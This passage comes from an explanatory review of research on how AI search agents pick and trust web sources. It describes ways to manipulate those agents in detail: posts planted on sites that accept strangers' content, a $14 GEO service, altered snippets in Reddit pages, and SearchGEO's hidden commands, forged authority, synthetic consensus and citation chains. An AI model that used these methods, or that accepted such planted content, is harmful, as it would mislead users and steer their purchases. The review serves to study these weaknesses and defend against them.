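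The researchers tested this explanation on a tiny transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with 800 artificial questions. In the first phase, it learned that a strong source was right about 47.5% of the time and that a weak source was no better than chance, at 25%. In the second, the researchers rewarded it equally for choosing either source's suggestion. Afterwards, the weak source substantially influenced its answers even though the source's suggestions still carried no information, but the strong source still had more influence. The average shifts were also roughly constant over the middle range of probabilities, as in the real models.

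Part of this resemblance comes from the researchers' choices. They analysed the model after 5,000 training steps because its curves then looked like those of the language models. They also rewarded hint-following directly, whereas commercial developers are more likely to reward it by accident, for example when raters prefer answers that agree with them. The experiment shows that a reward can produce the pattern. Guo and colleagues say it does not show that rewards caused it in Qwen, Gemma or SmolLM3, because they lacked the earlier versions of those models needed to measure A, B and C.

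### How much of a site preference comes from post-training

The evidence on preferences for particular sites has the same gap. Song and colleagues looked at the 12 sites that appeared most often in their shopping, hotel and academic searches. For 10 of them, no model preferred the site while another avoided it. The models came from companies that do their own post-training, so shared pretraining text is a simpler explanation for this agreement. But the companies could also use similar raters or train on one another's outputs.

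Models also seem to pick up some citation habits from web text. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) asked models and people which sentences need a citation. Every model except the smallest Llama was substantially more likely than people to choose sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "Citation needed". The researchers attribute this to how often that label appears in training data. If they are right, later training on human feedback did not remove the habit.

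Other evidence is more consistent with post-training having an effect. Miroyan and colleagues compared two Perplexity models that used the same search system. The reasoning model cited community sites and blogs more, and Wikipedia less, than the other model. Users' votes favoured the same pattern. Differences in the models' training could explain the difference in citations, but so could the extra reasoning before each answer.

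Reinforcement learning could create site preferences without anyone judging the sources. If an agent earns a reward only for a correct final answer, training reinforces visits to whichever sites supplied correct answers to the training questions. This is a reasonable way to learn reliability if the training questions resemble what users ask. But an agent trained mostly on trivia could learn to trust sites with accurate trivia, and training would do little to make it cautious if nobody had planted false pages on those topics. A separate reward for source quality could help, but someone would have to decide which sources are good.

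Published instructions such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly leave open which sites count as reliable. A human or AI grader applying a general rule about reliable sources therefore has to decide which sites it covers, and brings any existing preference for familiar names to that decision.

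## How search and retrieval decide what the model sees

A model's preference for a site can affect an answer only if a search returns that site. *ATTRICITE* (2026), which tests whether models can find the paper that a passage should cite, separates two kinds of error. In a retrieval failure, the right paper never appears in the search results. In a selection failure, it appears but the model picks another. The model can pick only from what it has retrieved, so:

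accuracy = retrieval recall × selection accuracy

Retrieval recall is the share of cases in which the right paper appears in the results. Selection accuracy is the share of those cases in which the model picks it. If a search finds the right paper 60% of the time and the model picks it 90% of those times, overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Even if the model always picked the right paper when it appeared, overall accuracy would be only 60%.

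*MetaSyn* (2026) improved the search while keeping the same model, GPT-5.4. The task was to find the studies used in published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Moving those studies to the top of the search results raised the share of them in one agent's final list from 30.3% to 48.8%. A simpler system that searched only once barely improved, from 48.4% to 48.6%. Its search had already found 91.7% of the studies, but the model left almost half of those out of its final list.

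### How a page reaches the model

A search engine can return only the pages in its index. It estimates how well each of them matches the query, usually with one or both of the methods that *ScholarGym* (2026) describes. Lexical retrieval looks for shared words, most often with a formula called BM25. With common settings and a page of average length, each query word adds this much to the page's score:

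rarity of the word × 2.2f / (f + 1.2)

Here f is the number of times the word appears on the page. One appearance multiplies the word's rarity by 1, three appearances by 1.57, and ten by 1.96, so each further repetition adds less. Embedding retrieval uses a neural network to turn the query and each page into lists of numbers, then finds pages whose numbers are close to the query's. It can match "vitamin D dose" to a page about how much cholecalciferol to take, even if the two share no words.

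Neither method checks whether the page is true. A shop's page titled "Best vitamin D3 brand" matches that query better than a laboratory's PDF titled "Cholecalciferol content of 40 commercial preparations", although the PDF is better evidence. Commercial engines add other signals, such as links from other sites. A reranker may then score the results for credibility, but it can't promote a page that the first search missed. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) found that stronger rerankers gained more from a better set of candidates, and that rewriting the query with a language model didn't consistently improve the search.

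The model may not correct for this, because relevance also affects how it weighs a passage. Wan and colleagues found that making a passage more relevant to the question persuaded models more than adding scientific references did. A page written to match a query therefore has an advantage in both the search ranking and the model's judgment.

What the model sees also depends on how many pages the agent opens. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), frontier models writing long research reports made 73 to 211 tool calls each. An agent answering a single question may make only one or two, and its answer then depends heavily on the first results.

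### One false article at the top

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, tested what happens when the first search result is false. They used a language model to help generate four small artificial internets, which held thousands of articles in total. Each had 19 or 20 sites, including news outlets, blogs, research sites and conspiracy sites. They gave 43% of the sites low credibility, and they knew which claims were true because they had generated the facts. They discarded any question that a strong model could answer without searching, which left 587 questions.

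The agents could run searches and open articles practically without limit. Search results showed titles, snippets and domains. In the adversarial condition, the researchers put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. They tailored it to the question's topic and made it convincing with details such as invented statistics and study names. All the truthful articles remained available. Each model answered every question ten times in each condition.

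| Model | Accuracy, ordinary search | Accuracy, false article on top | Tool calls, ordinary search | Tool calls, false article on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Two other models, o4-mini and o1-mini, almost never searched and scored close to zero in both conditions. People who answered a small sample of questions from one of the artificial internets scored 98% with ordinary search and 93% with the false article, so the questions were still answerable.

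The agents hardly searched more when the top result contradicted the other articles. More searching didn't guarantee a correct answer. GPT-5 made 162 tool calls for one question about a timeline of regulations and still put the events in the wrong order.

The models also kept reporting high confidence. Shah and Ozgur asked for a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer and calculated the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. GPT-5's error rose from 29.8 points with ordinary search to 64.1 with the false article. If GPT-5 was overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus this error. Its confidence would then have fallen by 13 points, from about 95% to 82%, while its accuracy fell by 47.

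Shah and Ozgur suggest that models treat a high rank as a sign of strong evidence. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the false article was both first in the list and tailored to the question. Separating the effect of rank from the effect of tailoring would require placing the same article lower in the list, but they report results only for the top position.

Other evidence on rank is mixed. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rank products and services from search snippets, then shuffled the snippets. Well-known names moved an average of 2.3 places in its rankings and obscure ones 4.15, so order seems to matter more when the model knows little about the subject. Telling the model to use only the snippets cut the movement for obscure names to 0.46 places. SearchGEO, a newer test of manipulated search results, found that a planted page's rank had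 little effect on agents.

The drop in accuracy also doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds, since an agent can get a question wrong without endorsing the false claim. All six models are from OpenAI, released in 2024 and 2025, and worked from a basic prompt with no advice about checking sources. The study shows that one well-placed page can mislead such agents even when correct evidence is plentiful, but not how often this happens with current products.

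Anthropic reports a related problem on the real web in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 engineering post that Willison (2025) quotes. Human testers noticed that the company's early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to attract search traffic, over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped, though Anthropic gives no figures. The improvement suggests that the models could already recognise better sources but hadn't been applying that ability. Ashkinaze and colleagues saw something similar when they prompted models to rate an outlet before updating their answers.

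### How AI search compares with ordinary search

Audits of commercial products show how far their sources differ from ordinary search results. They usually measure overlap with Jaccard similarity:

J = sources in both lists / sources in either list

Two lists of ten that share three sources contain 17 different sources, so J = 3/17 = 0.18.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same average similarity between Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews, the summaries it places above them, using results collected for 11,500 queries in December 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also used Google Search, had a similarity of 0.16 with the ordinary results and 0.11 with AI Overviews. Random variation explains part of the difference, since repeating a query gave similarities of 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

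AI Overviews and Gemini relied less on popular sites than ordinary search did. The first source came from one of the 1,000 most popular domains for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both were also less likely to return government and educational sites.

Two ordinary search engines can disagree as much as a search engine and a language model do, so low overlap does not by itself mean that the model has rejected the search engine's judgment. On a similarity measure that gives more weight to the top results, Grossman and colleagues found a score of 0.14 between Google and Bing on 100 queries, and 0.23 between Google and AI Overviews on the main set.

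*Navigating the Shift* covered AI products from more companies, using 1,000 requests for rankings such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". The domains they cited overlapped with those in Google's top ten by an average of 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity Sonar Pro. The AI products also cited newer pages than Google returned. For requests about cars, the median age of the pages that could be dated was 148 days for Claude and 493 days for Google. Newer pages may be more accurate on current products and prices, but they have had less time to earn a reputation.

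Whether AI search uses more reliable sources than ordinary search depends on which results are compared. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries and rated sites with Lin's reliability scores, which range from 0 to 1. Sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, and sites on the same first page of results averaged 0.611. But half the links on those pages went to social media and other platforms with little editorial control. Among the top three results, ordinary search scored slightly higher, at 0.753 to 0.736. The scores covered only 60% of the AI Overviews' citations and 49% of the first-page links. On average, 29.8% of the domains an AI Overview cited did not appear on the first page.

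Results were less favourable for medical questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five. Ordinary search returned academic health systems and government health services more often, while AI Overviews cited more commercial health publishers.

Language models wrote some of the cited pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four products and ran the cited pages through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Of the 19,154 pages they could read, Pangram classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

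The true share is probably higher, because Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts but missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news. The audit shows that the AI products' search and selection steps let many AI-written pages through, but it doesn't show that the products favour such pages, because it has no ordinary search results for comparison. An AI-written page can still be accurate, but if a model wrote it from memory, another model that cites it may be treating a guess as independent evidence.

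A single bad page can also determine an answer. Hours before Jake Paul boxed Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview listing Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but the claim appeared in only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

### Publishers that block AI crawlers

Publishers also affect which pages a model can read. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away, though compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

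Suppose ten reputable pages and two misinformation pages cover a story, and sites block the agent's crawler at those rates. About four reputable pages and 1.8 misinformation pages remain, so misinformation's share rises from 17% to 31%. The real effect is probably smaller, because many sites block only some crawlers. But even a smaller shift is worrying, because the agent loses good evidence before it can judge the sources.

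Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, *Nature* and *The New York Times*, that appeared regularly in both Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews but never in Gemini's citations. All of them block Google-Extended, the setting that keeps a site's content out of Gemini's training and searches. AI Overviews also cited sites that block Google-Extended less often than ordinary search returned them. Google says the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews, and the researchers don't know what explains the difference.

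Licensing deals, by contrast, give an AI company access to particular publishers. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT's top news source was *The Guardian*, which has licensing agreements with AI companies. *The Guardian* is also widely read and free to access, so this doesn't prove that the deals led ChatGPT to cite it more. According to *ChatGPT's top news sources revealed*, the BBC was missing from ChatGPT and Gemini but present in AI Overviews and Perplexity. OpenAI told City AM that it respects the BBC's choice to withhold its content. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Perplexity cited the BBC even though the broadcaster blocks Perplexity's crawlers.

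During Xu and colleagues' audit in March and April 2026, publishers could keep their pages out of AI Overviews only through controls that also affected their ordinary search listings. In June, the UK's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers opt out without losing their ranking, and Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reported that Google would extend the option worldwide. A publisher that opts out could still lose its place in Top Stories, because Google has begun putting those news listings inside AI Overviews, according to Southern (2026) in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*. Publishers that sign new content deals with Google can't opt out, as Tobitt (2026) noted in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*. If many respected outlets opt out, the sources cited in AI Overviews could get worse without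 any change to the model.

### What citations reveal about trust

The number of times a product cites a site depends on how often its search returns the site and how often the model then cites it, so citation counts alone can give the wrong idea of which sites the model prefers. Suppose that, over 100 questions, the search returns a health agency 50 times and a testing laboratory 10 times, and the model cites the agency 25 times and the laboratory 8 times. The agency gets about three times as many citations, even though the model cites the laboratory 80% of the times it is returned and the agency only 50%.

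Calculating those rates requires the full list of results the model received, which companies seldom disclose. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs for 13,929 answers from early 2025. The median Perplexity answer had 10 relevant pages in its log and 5 citations, while the median Gemini answer had 4 pages and no citations. GPT-4o's median was 2 for both pages and citations, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had removed uncited pages from the logs. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations didn't appear in its logs.

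Even with complete logs, a citation could be explained by something other than the model's trust in the page, such as the page's position or its fit to the question. The product's design can also affect which pages are cited. AI Overviews cited YouTube and other Google-owned sites more often than ordinary search returned them, but this is weak evidence that the underlying model considers YouTube reliable.

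A citation also doesn't prove that the model relied on the page. In *Cited but Not Verified*, most models' links worked and led to relevant pages, but scores for whether the pages supported the claims ranged from 24% to 77%. Models add material from memory too. *Navigating the Shift* found that an average of 16% of the names in GPT-4o's product rankings appeared in none of the retrieved snippets.

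Citation audits are therefore good evidence of which sites users are likely to see, but poor evidence of which sites the model trusts.

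## Placing pages where agents will cite them

A manipulator can also use citation audits to choose where to publish. Many of the sites most cited by AI products accept posts from strangers. Reddit may rank well in search because of years of useful discussion, but a comment that a seller posted this morning appears under the same domain. If an agent judges the page by its domain, the seller benefits from a reputation that other people built. Spammers have long exploited reputable hosts in ordinary search for the same reason.

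### Favoured sites that accept strangers' posts

Liu and colleagues call this weakness a "citation–governance gap". An AI company decides which sites its product cites, but a different company usually decides who may publish on them. To measure the gap, the researchers asked ten AI products 120 questions in March 2026. Four of the products were from the English-language web and six were from the Chinese-language web. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

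The products varied widely in how much they relied on a few domains. The 20 most-cited domains supplied 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, Baidu's assistant. A fifth of Wenxin's citations went to one publishing site that Baidu owns. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, took 25.9% of its citations from ByteDance domains, 13.5 times the share those domains had in the other products. This preference probably reflects ownership more than accuracy.

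The products' top-20 domain lists overlapped little, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.20, or about seven shared domains per pair. A post that reaches one product's users may therefore never reach another's.

On average, 8.2 of a product's ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish. This counts domains, not pages, so a YouTube citation could still lead to a broadcaster's video. Liu and colleagues then tried to publish harmless test posts on 22 such sites, using up to three accounts on each. Fifteen had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or without any visible delay. Among the stricter sites, Reddit required karma, the points users earn when others approve of their posts, and its communities often deleted newcomers' posts. Yahoo accepted articles only from partner media.

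Posts by ordinary users also tend to rank high. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) collected ten search results for each of 225 product questions in Chinese. Pages that any account holder could write ranked first for 52.4% of the questions, but second for only 25.3%.

### An invented concept, cited within a week

Liu and colleagues tested whether posts on favoured sites reach the AI products' answers by writing about things that didn't exist, such as the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an engineering method with invented test results. They first checked that neither the AI products nor ordinary web searches returned anything about it. The posts contained distinctive names and numbers, called markers, that could have come only from those posts.

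They did the same for an invented keyboard. The third topic was a real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and its marker was an invented statistic from an invented research firm. They published one article per topic on each of nine sites that the products already favoured, and asked the products about the topics every day for a week.

All of the ten products except DeepSeek and Qwen cited the invented concept within seven days. The percentages in the table cover only the products that cited a post, starting from the day each first cited one.

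| Topic | Products that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Across all ten products and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited one of the posts and 7.5% contained a marker.

A citation often had no visible effect on the text. After Tencent's assistant Yuanbao first cited a post about the concept, it cited one in every answer but never used a marker. Doubao used a marker in 66% of its answers. Even a marker shows only that the post's content reached the answer. The product may have attributed the claim to a source or questioned it, so neither the citation rate nor the marker rate measures endorsement.

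The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a toy and a theme park, and published three posts about each. Nine topics appeared in at least one answer. The tenth, a scented storage box, appeared in none, apparently because the products misread its name and searched for something else. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. A photography project appeared in answers from eight products, and a smart-home device in answers from three. DeepSeek cited no posts about any of the ten topics.

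### The site matters more than the number of posts

Liu and colleagues also compared favoured sites with sites that the products rarely or never cited. They wrote matched pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations and put one article from each pair on each kind of site. The article on the favoured site appeared in the answers first in all five cases.

They then added posts to the less favoured sites until one was cited. The most successful of these sites needed 20 posts. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts produced no citation within a week. The researchers don't estimate how many posts on a less favoured site generally match one on a favoured site, because the destinations and the sites varied together.

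Extra posts on a favoured site brought smaller and smaller gains. One post about an invented topic led to 24 citations across the ten products, while 20 posts about another led to 128, only about five times as many. The difference in topics could account for part of the gap.

Deleting a post didn't immediately remove its content from the answers. The researchers took down all 27 articles from the first experiment after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept on day 15. Products may use stored copies of pages or search indexes that are slow to update. A false claim could therefore keep appearing in answers for a while after a site's moderators remove the post.

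### What $14 buys

Companies sell this kind of visibility as GEO. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, eight serving the Chinese market and five serving the English-language market. Advertised starting prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Some claimed to have hundreds of clients, which the researchers did not verify.

To test one service, the researchers invented an imaging technique and posed as scientists seeking publicity for a recent publication about it. They paid a vendor $14, and within 28 minutes it had placed 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers.

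The vendor used accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. Checks aimed at new accounts would have missed them, although a check for sudden changes of subject might have caught them. One purchase is enough to prove that such a service can work, but not to estimate how often it does. The vendor's job was also easier because nobody else had written about the technique.

Chinese state television drew wide attention to the trade on 15 March 2026. According to Luo and Chen, who cite the *South China Morning Post*, its annual consumer-rights programme exposed operators who planted fake reviews online and could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of leading Chinese assistants within hours. A television exposé is likely to feature a success, so the programme is better evidence that the trade exists than of how often it works.

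### Adding a sentence to a page that agents already read

If a page already in the search results accepts additions, a manipulator can add to it instead of getting a new page into the results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. The searches kept returning the same pages, so one bad page could make up more of what an agent read than the number of searches would suggest.

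The researchers, from Cornell Tech, ran 176 questions in 11 groups through three open systems called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Each group covered one subject, such as cancelling an internet contract or finding a restaurant. They measured how widely an agent relied on a page with its recurrence:

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieved the page / questions in the group

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of the pages the three systems retrieved, and most of these were on Reddit. Someone who adds text to a page that is retrieved for many questions can therefore reach many users without knowing how they will phrase them.

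The researchers didn't post anything on the live web. For each group and system, they chose the user-generated page that came up most often. Whenever the agent retrieved it, their software added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the page's search snippet. The invented name never appeared in a report unless the agent had retrieved the altered page, so:

P(name in report) = P(page retrieved) × P(name in report, given retrieval)

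For Co-STORM, this gives 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307.

| System | Page retrieved | Name in report, given retrieval | Name in report overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The 38% to 51% range in the paper's abstract covers only the runs that retrieved the altered page. Across all runs, the invented name appeared in 22% to 37% of reports.

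The snippet test favored the attacker because it always included the planted sentence, whereas a search engine shows only about 25 words of a page and might leave that sentence out. A second version gave the agents whole Reddit threads, with a longer passage added at the end of three threads per group. The planted text typically made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the invented name appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports. Neither version tested whether moderators would have removed the planted text before the agents retrieved it.

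OmniThink was the hardest system to manipulate. It keeps only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, and this filter sometimes dropped the planted text. But the filter measures relevance, not credibility, so it could still keep a planted passage that closely matches the subject.

All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be more careful. The researchers couldn't test commercial products without publishing false material, so they counted those products' citations instead. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent. Attackers may therefore have fewer chances to influence OpenAI's product, although a page can influence a report that doesn't cite it.

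In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman says that many agents treat similarity to the question as a stand-in for accuracy. That fits Wan and colleagues' results on relevance. Triedman adds that the agents in effect rely on the judgment of volunteer moderators, who are under growing pressure from companies. A biohacking forum on Reddit banned discussion of peptides because disguised promotion had overwhelmed it. Reddit told 404 Media that it has 20 years of experience detecting manipulated content and that such promotion can backfire when users notice it.

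### Cases on the open web

The BBC reporter Thomas Germain described a much simpler trick in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. In February 2026, he published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that didn't exist. Germain says the article took 20 minutes to write, in a passage that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Poisoning AI Training Data*.

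Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. The products that repeated it sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, and seemed to treat it as more credible for a while after Germain edited it to say it wasn't one. Despite the title of Schneier's post, the false answers almost certainly came from live search, because developers don't retrain their models overnight.

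Scammers can plant web pages so that someone who asks an AI system for a company's support line gets a scammer's number. Gizmodo reported on research by Aurascape, an AI security company, into such false numbers in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Aurascape has a commercial interest in publicising these threats, and individual examples can't show how common they are.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports an audit in which the company Podqi questioned Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini about 151 brands, asking where to buy them and what their regional websites were. Podqi counted sites as risky if they impersonated real retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

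Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Podqi has its own commercial interests, and Landymore doesn't explain what the company sells or how it checked the sites. The audit also doesn't establish that the shops' owners were trying to influence AI products, since some shops may simply have ranked well in ordinary search.

### Why obscure questions are easier to capture

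Germain's topic was a data void, a query with so few good pages that almost any page will be retrieved. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's search data for the topic showed a flat line. Nobody else had a reason to write about it, and a single page was enough to dominate it. The agent also had no other source to compare with Germain's, and models made the most errors under that condition in the SMeL Test.

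A careful reader would treat the lack of other pages about an event as evidence against it. Suppose 5% of real championships and 95% of invented ones have no coverage on any other site. Finding no other coverage then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.95, which divides the odds that the championship happened by 19. For a small new café, the same lack of coverage is much weaker evidence. If half of real new cafés have no other coverage, and the figure for invented ones is still 95%, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.95, and the odds fall only by about half. An invented local business is therefore harder to detect than an invented championship, even for a reader who reasons well.

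Data voids may also explain why Germain's personal website succeeded when 40 posts on a WordPress site failed. The WordPress posts concerned a real destination, so they had to compete with other pages about it. Germain's site may also have been better established with search engines.

A void can close once other people write about the claim. In a comment under Schneier's post, a reader shared a Grok answer that described Germain's article as deliberately fake and mentioned the news coverage. But the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about them.

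Luo and Chen conclude that models resist manipulation better when they know the real brands. They replaced the main brand in the top three search results with an invented one and asked 12 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, for a recommendation. On average, the models recommended the invented brand 81.7% of the time for restaurants and 22.8% for phones and computers. An unfamiliar phone maker is suspicious because a few famous companies dominate the market, whereas most real restaurants are unfamiliar to a model.

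Zhang and colleagues saw a similar difference between topics. When Co-STORM retrieved the altered page, it mentioned the invented alternative to a roadside assistance service in 67% of reports and the invented cryptocurrency in 30%. They suggest the model was more sceptical of an unknown currency.

Within a subject, agents can also be more likely to retrieve planted text when the question is obscure. In the main Cornell experiment, the agents never retrieved the altered page for questions about weight-loss supplements, possibly because health authorities' pages dominated the results. The researchers later tested 460 questions, adapted from online communities, about compounds with little or no good evidence behind them. Co-STORM retrieved planted text for 21.5% of these questions and mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. People asking about poorly studied compounds most need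 a cautious answer, but agents have few good pages to base one on.

### How much this says about well-covered questions

The high citation rates for invented concepts are partly due to the questions asked. Liu and colleagues first asked what the concept was, which a user would do only after hearing of it elsewhere. A seller usually needs to appear in answers to questions people already ask, where established pages compete for the same few citations.

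The debate about junior programmers is the closest that study came to such a question, and only three products cited the posts. The researchers warn that the topic, the competition and the kind of question all changed together, so the weaker result can't be attributed to competition alone.

Luo and Chen's result for phones shows that a well-known market isn't fully protected, but their main test assumed that the attacker controlled the top three results. A single altered page was far less effective unless it ranked first, where it fooled the two most susceptible models in 27% of cases. In any lower position, it fooled models in only 1% to 4% of cases. SearchGEO found that rank had little effect. The results may differ because Luo and Chen's models received a fixed set of pages and couldn't search further.

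The public cases can't fill this gap, because we seldom know how many attempts failed. Researchers also have good reasons not to plant harmful claims on the live web. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and public safety from all their experiments, and Zhang and colleagues altered only their own copies of search results. So neither group measured how often a planted page could change a commercial product's answer to a medical question that reliable sources already cover well.

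## Faking authority and independent agreement

SearchGEO, a test that Chen and colleagues ran on 13 models, counts how often an agent endorses the claim on a planted page. It assumes that the manipulator has already gotten the page into the search results.

The 44 questions are requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each one, the researchers invented a product or service, such as a diabetes supplement, and had GPT-5.4-mini write pages promoting it in the style of real search results. They then edited the pages by hand to remove signs of machine writing. The agent's first search always returned the planted pages. Any later search for something less closely related returned ordinary results from the live web.

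The planted material took six forms:

- **Hidden commands:** invisible parts of a page instruct AI systems to favour the product.
- **Hidden claims:** the same invisible parts contain made-up evidence for the product.
- **Misleading snippet:** the search summary praises the product, but the page never mentions it.
- **Forged authority:** one page appears to come from an institution or expert, with invented credentials.
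- **Synthetic consensus:** three pages of different kinds, such as a news article and a forum thread, recommend the product without mentioning one another.
- **Citation chain:** an official-looking page recommends the product, a review cites that page, and a forum post cites both.

GPT-5.4-mini also judged whether each answer endorsed the product. A recommendation counted even if it came with advice to consult a professional. No answer to the clean versions endorsed an invented product, so the planted pages caused the endorsements. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

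| Manipulation | Average of 13 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Hidden claims | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Misleading snippet | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Forged authority | 14.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 27.3 |
| Synthetic consensus | 24.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 34.1 | 72.7 |
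| Citation chain | 37.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| All six | 13.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 20.1 | 31.4 |

Models that almost never obeyed a hidden command often accepted visible false evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse instructions, which these pages don't contain. It isn't clear from the table whether agreement persuades models more than authority does, because the forged authority was a single page and the last two manipulations used three pages.

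The success rate of synthetic consensus also varied by subject, from 42.0% on legal questions and 38.5% on technology questions to only 10.5% on finance questions and 8.4% on health questions. The legal result may be partly due to wording, since the researchers phrased those questions so that the answer could include a service.

A failed attack could still influence the answer. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it had shifted from a correct reference answer towards the attacker's goal. Of the citation-chain attacks that failed to get an endorsement, 15.0% still moved the score by at least 0.3 compared with the same model's answer without an attack. Asking the agent to check its own work might not help. After successful attacks on technology questions, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while an outside model with no information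 about the attack rated them at 0.30.

The most resistant models resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched little and seems to have relied on memory. But MiniMax-M2.7 searched even less and endorsed the invented product in 17.4% of cases, so searching less doesn't by itself protect a model.

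### What five agreeing sources are worth

Synthetic consensus works if the agent treats related pages as independent evidence. Suppose five review sites say that a VPN service keeps no logs, and each site is right 60% of the time on such yes-or-no questions. One site's likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If all five investigated separately, their combined ratio is:

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

If five sites independently make the same claim, and each is 1.5 times as likely to make it when it is true as when it is false, a reader who began with even odds should give the claim a probability of 88%. If four of the sites copied the fifth, the combined ratio stays at 1.5 and the probability is only 60%.

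Usually the reader doesn't know whether the sites copied each other. If c is the probability that all five share one origin, the ratio becomes:

(c × 0.6 + (1 − c) × 0.6⁵) / (c × 0.4 + (1 − c) × 0.4⁵)

With c at 10%, this is 0.130 / 0.049, or about 2.6. Even a small chance of copying removes most of the value of the extra sites. Copies always agree, whereas five independent sites of this quality would all support a true claim only 7.8% of the time. Complete agreement among mediocre sources therefore suggests a shared origin, and in this example it raises the probability of one from 10% to 56%.

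Even a ratio of 1.5 is too high if the sites all got the claim from the VPN company's marketing department. The company would make the claim whether or not it was true, so the ratio is 1 no matter how many sites repeat it.

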